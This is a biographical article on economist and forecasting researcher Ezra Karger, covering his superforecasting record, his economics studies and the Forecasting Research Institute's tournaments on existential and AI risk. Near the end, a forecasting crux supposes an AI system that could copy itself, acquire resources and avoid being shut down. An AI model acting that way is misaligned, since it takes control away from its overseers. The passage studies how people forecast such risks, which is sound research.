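# Ezra Karger: economist and forecasting researcher

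## From economics student and superforecaster to research director

Ezra Karger is a senior economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, one of the twelve regional banks in the United States' central banking system. He writes memos there on the state of the economy and studies how government policies affect children and households. He also directs research at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which he co-founded in 2022. His work there examines how well people, and now AI systems, can predict events and how to improve their predictions. He entered forecasting research as a participant in other people's experiments, did very well in them, and ended up working with the psychologist who ran them.

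In the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger divided his work into three parts: how past policies affected people, how the economy is doing now, and what people believe about the future and why they disagree. The third part includes their beliefs about what would happen under different policies. His forecasting research can therefore address the same question as his economics, the effect of a policy, by asking people beforehand instead of estimating it from records afterwards.

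### Chicago, Boston and back

Karger earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics, statistics and economics from the University of Chicago in 2014, and won an award for his economics coursework and senior thesis. According to his CV on the Chicago Fed's website, he then worked for a year as an analyst in Boston at Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm, before returning to Chicago for graduate school. He held a doctoral fellowship from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, from 2015 to 2020. He received his master's in 2017 and his doctorate in 2021.

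He also worked with government records during these years. In 2017 and 2018 he was a fellow at the Illinois Department of Employment Security, the agency that pays the state's unemployment benefits. Since 2017 he has also held Special Sworn Status at the Census Bureau, which lets outside researchers work with confidential data under the same duty of secrecy as the bureau's own staff.

Karger drew on such material for his dissertation, *Essays on the Measurement of Income in Economic Analysis* (Karger, 2021), in which he argued that economists who judge a policy by its effect on wages alone will misjudge it. He made the case in two chapters, one on the public libraries that Andrew Carnegie paid for in the early twentieth century and one on the lifetime earnings of black and white men. A third chapter covers methods for finding the same person in successive censuses. In the front matter, he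 names no committee or adviser but thanks some twenty people, including Peter Nencka, Derek Neal, Enrico Berkes and Daniel Aaronson, who have all written papers with him. Aaronson and Bhash Mazumder, whom he also thanks, are economists at the Chicago Fed.

Karger had joined the bank as a resident scholar in 2019, two years before he finished his doctorate, and became an economist on its staff in 2021. *Ezra Karger*, a short profile from the Washington research funder Equitable Growth, lists him in the bank's microeconomics group and records a $77,000 grant in 2019 for work on antitrust enforcement. The bank gave him its Agility Award in 2020 and its President's Award for Excellence in 2021. In 2023 he won the Larry Neal Prize for the best article in the journal *Explorations in Economic History*. His CV lists only one accepted article in that journal, a paper with Berkes and Nencka on locating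 places named in old records.

### The Good Judgment Project

Karger began forecasting alongside his consulting job. Around 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament to find out whether ordinary people's predictions, properly combined, could improve on what the agencies had. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, entered a team called the Good Judgment Project. He was known for his finding that an attentive reader of the *New York Times* could at least compete with political experts, as his interviewer put it in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*. The project recruited members of the public through a website, asked them for probabilities on questions about world affairs, and scored their answers once the outcomes were known.

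Karger signed up after college and, as he recalled in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, spent much of that year forecasting on "random geopolitical questions". In 2015 the project named him a superforecaster, a term for someone whom a forecasting tournament, originally this one, has identified as unusually accurate. The label reflects a track record and doesn't imply expertise in any subject. Tetlock's superforecasters were interesting because they kept doing well in tournament after tournament, which lucky guessers would not.

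The Brier score is the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. One who gives it a 50% chance scores 0.25 either way.

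Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. The average score is then *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster cannot change the second term, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The first term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. Forecasters who shade their estimates towards 50% for safety, or overstate their confidence, should therefore expect a worse average score.

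The same formula gives small penalties for large relative errors about unlikely events, which matters for Karger's later work. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to an event with a true probability of 5%, the estimate is double the true risk, but the average penalty is only 0.0025, which is hard to notice amid the random variation in scores over a few dozen questions. Karger said that when he started forecasting, he had no clear sense of whether 5% and 10% were very different, and that he learned only through a lot of practice. He also credited following a lot of news and baseball, in which the better team loses often enough to teach a fan something about probability. He pointed out that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. The risks he later asked people about, such as human extinction, lie far outside that range.

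### Later contests

He stayed on as a research subject in the government tournaments that followed. His CV lists him as the most accurate forecaster in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition (2018), which combined human and machine forecasts, and as a member of the most accurate team in FOCUS (2019), another IARPA programme. The individual result is better evidence of his own skill, since a team's accuracy also depends on its other members. FOCUS later included questions about COVID-19, according to *Team achievements*, the well-known forecasting group Samotsvety's record of its own results.

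Karger placed seventh of 508 entrants in the 2022 edition of the annual prediction contest run by Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Entrants gave probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions after at most five minutes' research on each. The median superforecaster in the contest beat 84% of the other entrants, so Karger did well even for a superforecaster. But a single contest is a poor measure of skill. With hundreds of entrants, some will do well by chance, and a prize for first place also gives people a reason to gamble. The winner that year said he had deliberately looked for outcomes that few rivals would predict, because finishing last was no worse for him than finishing second.

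Karger entered again for 2023, when the contest had fifty questions and two modes. In Blind Mode, people answered much as before. In Full Mode, they could first study all the blind entries, consult prediction markets and take as long as they liked. Karger chose Full Mode and described his method in some detail for Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). He collected prices from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and compared them with the blind forecasts of only those superforecasters who had passed a test he had devised.

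The test used two of the contest's questions, on whether the S&P 500 share index and Bitcoin would rise during the year. If markets are roughly efficient, prices already reflect what the public knows, so nobody has good grounds to be nearly certain of a rise or a fall. Karger kept only the superforecasters who had put both chances between 30% and 80%. This was a clever test because it picked out people with sound judgement before any question had been settled. He then made adjustments by hand, giving the superforecasters less weight on questions where late news had made the blind entries out of date. On six questions, his final forecast was more than 15 percentage points from the average of his two sources.

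Only four of 4,215 entries beat him. (The post's counts for the two modes, about 3,300 and 460, add up to fewer, but this doesn't affect his place.) The post lists him fourth among the winners in Full Mode, which is a fairer comparison because everyone there had the same material to work from. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts and weights them by past performance, would have placed at the 99.5th percentile of the contest, below him.

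How much of this was luck? Five of the fifteen best entrants from 2022 came back for 2023, and on average they landed at the 88th percentile. That is good and not spectacular, and Astral Codex Ten concluded that most people who reach the top of such a table have a fair amount of skill and a helping of luck. It made a tentative exception for Karger, whose second high finish looked to Alexander like "mostly repeatable skill". That seems right, with the reservation that the two finishes measured somewhat different things. In the 2022 contest he relied on quick judgement. In the 2023 contest he was mainly choosing whom to believe, which is closer to what he does for a living. (The man with the highest score of all reported that he had not researched much.)

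Karger also reports on his CV that he finished first, as the most accurate forecaster, in the 2024 ACX Forecasting Tournament. Metaculus hosted the contest, which covered that year's events.

### From emails to an institute

Around 2018 or 2019, while still a doctoral student, Karger began emailing Tetlock about research ideas, and the emails led to joint projects. In one, they worked with Joshua Monrad and Barbara Mellers on reciprocal scoring, a way to reward forecasts on questions that nobody can settle in time. In 2021 Karger became a visiting scholar in the psychology department at Pennsylvania, Tetlock's university. In March 2022 Karger, Tetlock and Pavel Atanasov published a report on how to improve judgements of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

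By then they were planning a larger project. The philosopher Toby Ord had published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of the risks to humanity from nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence and other sources. Many people quoted the table, though it was one man's opinion across many fields. Then COVID-19 arrived, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what experts thought about such dangers but, as Karger explained in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, could not find one. The estimates they did find couldn't be compared because their definitions differed so much that an AI catastrophe, for example, could mean anything from public annoyance to extinction.

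The result was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters debated and forecast threats to humanity over the coming century. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions alone.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) grew out of this group and went public in late 2022, when the tournament was over but its data still needed analysis. FRI's launch announcement described the earlier research as a proof of concept, which had shown under clean conditions that some people forecast well but had not shown how to use their forecasts. FRI therefore planned to fill gaps in the science, such as forecasting very unlikely events, distant outcomes and subjects too complicated for a single question, and to make forecasts useful to decision-makers. Its first promised projects included a quick test for identifying accurate forecasters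 and "epistemic audits" to help organisations find the disagreements that mattered to their choices.

Karger has explained why the second line is needed. In the interview he cited a study by Michael Horowitz and co-authors of how US intelligence agencies tried crowd forecasts, found them accurate and then largely left them out of their reports. Analysts had little to gain from taking part, since people might remember a bad forecast and forget a good one, and decision-makers wanted reasons, not just a number. He saw some sense in this. As a counter-example, he said his colleagues at the bank do use an index of retail sales that he helps to produce, because they can see the data and the model behind it.

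The announcement named a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* page still lists Tetlock as chief scientist. According to Karger, Rosenberg runs the organisation with him and Tetlock. Rosenberg also co-wrote its main reports on existential risk, and Jacobs worked on the same reports. McCaslin posted the announcement and later co-wrote, with Karger and others, a 2024 report on choosing informative questions about AI risk. Page's role is less clear, because the announcement gives him no title and his name is not on any of the forecasting papers in Karger's CV.

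The announcement does not describe anyone as a founder of FRI, but Karger's CV lists him as a co-founder. *Astral Codex Ten* credited "Philip Tetlock and others" in a notice that Scene Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reproduces from the blog's archive. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither establishes which of the other four were also founders.

### Who paid

Karger's CV lists $1,500,000 for the tournament from the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charity, and $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker in San Francisco, gave a further $275,000 for planning.

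The dates of the grants are less clear than the amounts. The CV lists the first two in 2020, but Karger told Rodriguez that in the summer of 2021 he and Tetlock applied for money to run a tournament. Open Philanthropy dates its planning support to October 2021, which fits his recollection. However, he also recalled that *The Precipice* had just come out when they applied, and it was published in 2020. Either the CV dates the grants a year too early or he was conflating two applications.

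After FRI launched, Open Philanthropy became by far its largest known funder. Karger's CV lists a grant of $5,503,000 for 2022 to 2025, while the funder's page lists two grants totaling $6,305,675 over three years and notes that the amount was updated in June 2023. A later addition would explain the difference of about $800,000, so the funder's figure is the one to use. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) records a further $10,080,000 over three years, awarded in February 2025. The total since FRI's launch is therefore a little under $16.4 million.

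This is a lot of money from one source, and Open Philanthropy is not neutral about the subject. It made the earlier grants through its programme on global catastrophic risks, which it runs because it takes such risks seriously. From 2023, Karger was also one of its advisers. These ties are relevant when weighing FRI's work on existential risk. However, FRI prominently published the XPT's finding that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction well below the experts' figure, a result that a funder worried about such risks is unlikely to have wanted.

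### His posts in 2026

Karger was an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago according to his CV, whose newest entries date from 2024, and had become a senior economist by 2025, according to the staff list on the bank's *Our People* page. He was still there in mid-2026, according to *Details about Ezra Karger*, his entry in the bibliographic database EconPapers, last revised on 9 June. The two papers it lists for 2026 continue both halves of his work, one on high schools and opportunity in American history and the other on forecasts of what AI will do to the economy.

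Karger's CV lists him as still research director of FRI, a visiting scholar at Pennsylvania and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). On 25 February 2026, the funder announced in a notice on its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to fund fewer of the proposed projects than it had planned. The notice does not mention FRI, whose three-year award should last until early 2028. After that, FRI may have to look elsewhere for most of its money.

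## Research on libraries, lockdowns, antitrust and consumer spending

Karger is an applied microeconomist, meaning he uses data on people, households and firms to answer practical questions. Equitable Growth lists his fields as labour economics and industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete. As a staff economist at a regional Federal Reserve bank, he writes policy memos to keep the bank's leaders informed about the economy. The president of each regional bank joins the meetings where the Fed sets interest rates, normally eight a year. Staff economists also publish independent research under a disclaimer that the views are their own.

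### Comparing changes

Past policies are hard to judge because nobody can see what would have happened without them. Economists can rarely assign libraries or lockdowns at random, so they look for natural experiments, which are real events that affected some people or places but not similar ones. One common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group.

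Karger explained the method in his dissertation with an example about two pairs of brothers. Two families live in different towns in the same county in 1910, and each has a newborn son and a sixteen-year-old. In 1915 one town gets a grant for a public library and the other doesn't. In the town with the grant, the younger boy is five and can grow up with the library, but his brother is already twenty-one.

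Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older brother in the library town completes 9.0 years of schooling and the younger 9.6, while the brothers in the other town complete 8.8 and 9.3. The younger brother completes 0.6 more years than the older in the first town and 0.5 more in the second, so the estimated effect of the library is 0.1 years. Comparing only the two younger brothers would give 0.3, because the first family's sons got more schooling anyway. The estimate is right only if the two gaps would have been equal without the library, which no data can confirm directly.

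### Carnegie's libraries

Karger made this comparison across more than two million families. Carnegie paid for 1,618 public libraries in the United States between 1890 and 1921. Karger took men's records from the 1940 census, the first national census to record each person's schooling and income, and searched for the same men as boys in the 1900 to 1930 censuses. He matched 17.8 million of them, including 5.8 million with at least one matched brother.

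Men whose childhood town had received a grant by the time they were five had 0.57 more years of schooling than other men. Most of that gap came from differences between places and families. It fell to 0.18 years when Karger compared boys within neighbourhoods, and to 0.10 when he compared brothers. The high school graduation rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, from 26%.

The grants had no effect on wages, but they made men slightly more likely to have at least $50 of other income, such as profits from a farm or business. Karger attributed this to men moving from manual and factory jobs into clerical work, technical jobs and farming for themselves.

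One objection is that a town able to support a library was probably improving in other ways too. Karger tested this by pretending that the grants had come twenty years earlier or later, and the effect on schooling disappeared. College libraries, which children probably couldn't use, also had no effect. He then searched 8,000 pages of old books and reports to find when every public high school opened, and accounting for those openings left his estimate at 0.10 years.

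The study's evidence is weakest on income, the subject of its main argument. In 1940 the Census Bureau asked whether a man had received $50 or more besides wages, but not how much, so Karger had to estimate the amounts from the 1950 census and could not measure the effect on total income directly. He also left out women, whose surnames often changed, and estimated that about one in five matches joined the records of two different people. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller, so the true gain in schooling may be somewhat larger than he found.

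Gilpin, Karger and Nencka (2024) found in *The Returns to Public Library Investment* that capital spending on modern libraries raised visits, children's borrowing and children's attendance at events by 5–15% on average. Investment of $200 or more per student raised reading scores in nearby school districts slightly, by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations.

### Lockdowns

Karger measured the outcomes of the library grants twenty years or more after they were made, but during the Covid-19 pandemic he could measure responses within days. In *Do stay-at-home orders cause people to stay at home?*, Alexander and Karger (2020) determined when each American county's order took effect and combined the dates with phone location records, small-business revenue and card spending at large firms. The orders began between 17 March and 7 April 2020, so for three weeks the researchers could compare counties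 under orders with counties whose orders had not yet begun. They used an event study, a version of difference-in-differences for events with many starting dates, which lines up the counties by the day each order began and follows the changes day by day.

Within two days of a stay-at-home order, people travelled 6% less and made 7% fewer visits to non-essential businesses. Spending fell by 16% at small businesses and 13% at large retail chains. As a check, Alexander and Karger looked for a similar drop after each county's first Covid death and found none.

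The orders still explain only 15–20% of the total decline in mobility. They account for about a quarter of the revenue that small restaurants lost and half of what other small businesses lost. Many Americans had changed their behaviour before any government told them to. Distance travelled fell by 8% between 11 March, when the National Basketball Association suspended its season, and the day of the first order.

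The study's main weakness is its assumption that counties did nothing else relevant on the same day as their orders. Alexander and Karger read dozens of orders and the news coverage around them and found that the orders usually did not come with other measures, but they acknowledged that the assumption cannot be tested. They also found that Republican and Democratic counties responded similarly, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out some difference.

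### Stimulus payments

In April 2020 the US government began sending most adults $1,200. How much of it people would spend at once mattered to efforts to support the economy. Economists call the share of extra income that people spend their marginal propensity to consume. Karger and Rajan (2020), in *Heterogeneity in the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, identified the payments in anonymous account records from the data firm Facteus, where deposits of about $1,200 became common on 10 April. They compared recipients' daily spending in the two weeks before and after the money arrived.

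The 2021 revision of *Heterogeneity in the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, which covers 22,461 recipients, found that the payment raised spending by $546, or 46% of the money, within two weeks. Recipients used another 10% to pay off debt. An earlier version had estimated the increase in spending at $604. Recipients who lived from paycheck to paycheck spent 60% of the payment, while those who saved much of their income spent only 24%. Karger and Rajan calculated that a programme aimed at the people most likely to spend the money could have had the same effect on spending and debt payments for $246 billion instead of $296 billion.

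Their sample was not typical of the country. In the earlier version, deposits into the accounts that received $1,200 implied an average income of about $21,000 a year. Karger and Rajan also could not see people's other accounts or individual credit card purchases in that version. Reweighting the sample to resemble the US population lowered the estimate only to 44%, but reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits.

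Anna Sokolova, an economist at the University of Nevada, Reno, found a lower figure when she pooled 40 studies of payments during three recessions. On average, people spent less than a third of the money within three months, according to Equitable Growth's *Consumers initially spend less than a third of their stimulus checks*. The payments differed, so her result doesn't refute the higher figure, but either April 2020 or Facteus's customers were unusual.

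### Antitrust, and other papers

Equitable Growth's 2019 grant supported *Antitrust Enforcement Increases Economic Activity* (2023), by Tania Babina, Simcha Barkai, Jessica Jeffers, Karger and Ekaterina Volkova. They combined data on 3,055 antitrust lawsuits that the US Department of Justice brought between 1971 and 2018 with confidential Census Bureau records on workplaces. They focused on industries that serve local customers, and compared each industry in the states a lawsuit targeted with the same industry in other states. In the targeted states, employment in the industry rose by 5.4% and business formation by 4.1%, and the gains lasted.

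These effects are large for lawsuits. The main concern is that the department chooses its targets and may pick industries that were about to change anyway. The sales data also don't separate prices from quantities, so any benefit to customers is an inference. As of November 2026, EconPapers listed the study only as a working paper.

Several other papers also draw on historical or court records:

- **School closures in 1918.** With Philipp Ager, Katherine Eriksson, Peter Nencka and Melissa Thomasson, Karger found that closing schools during the flu pandemic had no detectable effect on children's later attendance, schooling or adult income.
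- **Sentencing.** With Andrew Jordan and Derek Neal, he used the random assignment of felony cases to judges in Chicago. In borderline cases, prison produced a lasting fall in new charges among first offenders but not among repeat offenders.
- **High schools.** *High Schools and the Uneven Rise in American Opportunity* (2026) continues his work on the spread of public high schools in the early twentieth century. Karger's CV lists what seems to be an earlier version, with Alison Doxey and Nencka.
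- **Lifetime earnings.** White men earned twice as much as black men in the 1940 census, but Karger calculated that white men born in 1900 earned 3.4 times as much over their lives. The difference is mostly due to early death: 48% of the black men in that generation died before the age of 30, against 26% of the white men. He later published this work with Anthony Wray.

"The Census Place Project", Karger's paper with Berkes and Nencka on locating old place names, won the 2023 Larry Neal Prize. A census entry may give a child's home only as "Precinct 16, Cahaba", and a researcher can't tell from that whether the child lived near a library.

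### CARTS

Karger's work on present conditions addresses the delay in official figures. The Census Bureau publishes its retail sales estimate around the middle of the following month. In July 2021 the bank launched the Chicago Fed Advance Retail Trade Summary (CARTS), a weekly index that anticipates this estimate. *Tracking U.S. Consumers in Real Time* (2021), by Daniel Aaronson, Scott Brave, Michael Fogarty, Karger and Spencer Krane, described the method. Brave has worked with Karger on most of the later versions.

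CARTS combines eight weekly series. Five come from companies that track purchases, and the others cover visits to shops, gasoline sales and consumer sentiment. Because all eight are imperfect, the authors use a dynamic factor model, which treats each series as a movement common to all eight plus its own noise. The model estimates the common movement and makes the weekly values agree with the Census Bureau's monthly total where one exists. For a month without an official total, it projects one from the weekly data and past sales.

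The model guarantees that its estimates match past official figures, so that agreement is not evidence of accuracy. This is why the two series look like a single line in the FRED Blog's *Early signals about retail sales*. A fair test compares projections made before an official figure is released with that figure.

The inputs also vary in quality. According to the Chicago Fed, card data from Bloomberg Second Measure had the highest correlation with official sales outside 2020, at 0.75, while consumer sentiment's was only 0.11. Facteus's correlation was 0.65 excluding 2020 but 0.25 including it. So the Facteus records that Karger and Rajan used tracked national sales poorly in the year they studied. This matters less because they followed the same accounts over a few weeks, but it is another reason not to treat their 46% as a national figure.

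The bank releases CARTS estimates twice a month, a preliminary one near the end of the month and a final one the day before the Census Bureau's own release. The Chicago Fed's *Tracking Holiday Spending with CARTS 2.2 and a New Dashboard* (2024) gives a typical preliminary estimate, that sales excluding cars rose by 0.4% in November 2024 and prices by 0.2%. Bank economists use such estimates to judge consumer spending before the official data arrive, and the press reports them. Reuters, in *US retail sales excluding autos likely rose further in September* (2025), reported an estimated rise of 0.5% and noted that higher prices probably explained part of it.

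### CHURN

In June 2025 Brave, Ben Henken and Karger introduced a counterpart for unemployment, the Chicago Fed Unemployment Rate Nowcast, or CHURN. A nowcast is an estimate of a current figure made before the official one is published. CHURN starts from the flows of people into and out of unemployment. If a share *s* of workers lose their jobs each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find one, the two flows balance when the unemployment rate is *s*/(*s* + *f*). If *s* is 1.5% and *f* is 35%, the rate is about 4.1%.

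CHURN estimates both flows from official surveys and faster indicators, including benefit claims, Google searches and online job advertisements. The Chicago Fed's *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025) reports that CHURN's average error was 0.20 percentage points in a test covering January 2018 to April 2025, compared with 0.24 for Bloomberg's consensus forecast and 0.31 for assuming no change.

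CHURN's advantage over the consensus forecast was small, and the test slightly favored CHURN because it used revised data that forecasters did not have at the time and because the consensus forecast is one of CHURN's inputs. Most of the advantage came in the years just after Covid-19 arrived, and since about 2023 CHURN has only roughly matched the consensus. An early estimate is still useful when it is no more accurate than the consensus. In September 2025 the bank began regular releases of the Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators, which use a similar method and now appear twice a month. Howard Schneider of Reuters noted that the indicators would give Fed officials an estimate of October's unemployment rate at their late-October meeting, when the latest official figure would be for September.

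### Where the records run out

All this work depends on past events and data. A difference-in-differences study needs an event that affected only some people, and a nowcast needs past months in which the fast data moved with the official figures. With these, Karger can answer narrow questions well, and some of the answers carry over to similar cases. For example, when the government sent a second round of payments in January 2021, people spent 39% of the money within two weeks, close to the 46% for the first round.

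These findings apply less well when circumstances change. Schools closed for far less time in 1918 than many did after 2020, so the earlier closures are a poor guide to the later ones. The stay-at-home estimates are also limited, because they cover the immediate response to a local order and leave out wider effects on the economy.

Karger has to work with people's judgements when he studies events without precedent, such as human extinction, because there is no earlier case to measure and there would be no unaffected county to compare. The absence of past catastrophes doesn't help much either. If a new technology had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year, fifty years would still pass without one about 95% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, fifty years would almost always pass without one. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence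 about which risk is correct, even though one is a thousand times the other.

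## What experts and superforecasters forecast in his studies

Karger collects forecasts from people with different kinds of knowledge and studies where they disagree. Their reasons for disagreeing can be informative even when nobody can yet tell who is right. The 2022 tournament was his largest project of this kind and shaped the later ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022, and its results cover 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. (FRI's series of posts *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers.) Most of the experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change.

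Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and voted on which teammates' comments were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

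Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. FRI set money aside to reward accuracy on the shorter-term questions in 2024 and 2030. A bonus paid in 2100 would not motivate participants, so for the distant risks they also predicted other groups' forecasts, a form of reciprocal scoring. The main results use participants' own forecasts, which were not rewarded.

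The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's people within five years. The first two rows include all the experts, while the rows for AI and nuclear war include only specialists in those fields. The AI figures are from the tournament's published results, as reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

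| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | about 0.004% |

As the last row shows, experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and similar risks, where millions of years of evidence give a rough rate, but disagreed about risks with no such record. Karger had thought that experts might instead be more worried about everything, perhaps because they handle small probabilities badly.

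The experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave a 2–3% chance.

Months of debate changed little. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" and was wary of reading much into even this change, because AI was in the news at the time and many experts had dropped out.

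A side experiment casts doubt on the absolute size of all these numbers. FRI asked several hundred members of the public the same questions and got medians of 5% for extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI. After it showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events, their medians fell to one in 15 million and one in 30 million. When FRI later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. As of 2024, FRI had not tried this on experts or superforecasters, so nobody knows how much their forecasts would change.

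### Experts or superforecasters?

Karger would not choose when Rodriguez asked him which group to trust. The superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but mostly on political questions a year or two ahead. The experts may be the first to notice when their field is changing fast. He also warned against averaging their forecasts, since the truth could be higher or lower than both. Three superforecasters had declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, and the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks to take part.

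He advised running any calculation with both numbers. If the decision comes out the same, the disagreement doesn't matter, and if it changes, one should be less sure of the decision. This advice is sound, but it gives little help to a policymaker whose decision does change.

The shorter-term questions might show which group was more accurate. In 2024 Karger predicted that the results would be muddled, with the experts perhaps ahead on AI, and he was right about both. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the 38 questions whose answers were known. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall.

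Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

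Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

These results do not show whose forecasts for 2100 to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The AI results favour the experts a little, but the four measures are closely related, so a single misjudgement about the pace of AI could have produced all four misses.

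The main criticism of the tournament was that its participants never properly engaged with each other's arguments. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had barely encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that they couldn't absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. Some participants also complained of low effort. Karger replied that people can say this of any such study, and that this one had drawn more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier ones. He had read the discussions as they happened and found some of them excellent, while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing".

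The first part of his reply is weak, because an objection that applies to every study may still be correct. He more readily conceded that the tournament asked too many questions, left the debates unstructured and relied on experts who volunteered, some of them close to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously. FRI gave a better answer to the objection by testing it.

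### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to spend eight weeks on that subject alone. In this adversarial collaboration, opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Karger credits Josh Rosenberg with leading it. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

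The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the XPT who had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

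A sceptical group and a concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their forecasts gave that spring's political response to AI as the reason. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments well. This is fairly good evidence that they didn't disagree simply because they misunderstood each other, though 22 people chosen for their disagreement can't represent everyone who holds these views.

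The search for cruxes disappointed Karger most. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned about 40 into forecasting questions, usually about events by 2030. People estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about AI risk if it happened.

Forecasters can rarely expect such questions to bring them much closer to agreement, and the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is already the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone whose estimate is 25% and who thinks a crux is 20% likely to happen. Their estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. The weighted average is 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, or 25, so this person expects to learn something but cannot expect their estimate to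 fall on average. Two consistent people can therefore expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is.

The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that a leading system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this about 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group would worry less if 2030 came without such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

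Several cruxes pointing the same way might change people's forecasts more than a single crux would, but the study could not test combinations. People may also be poor at predicting how they will change their minds, and Karger knew of no good data on that. Each group would update most on questions about its own allies, and much less on the views of the other group's authorities. Sceptics would update if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned if alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems act as people intend) changed their views.

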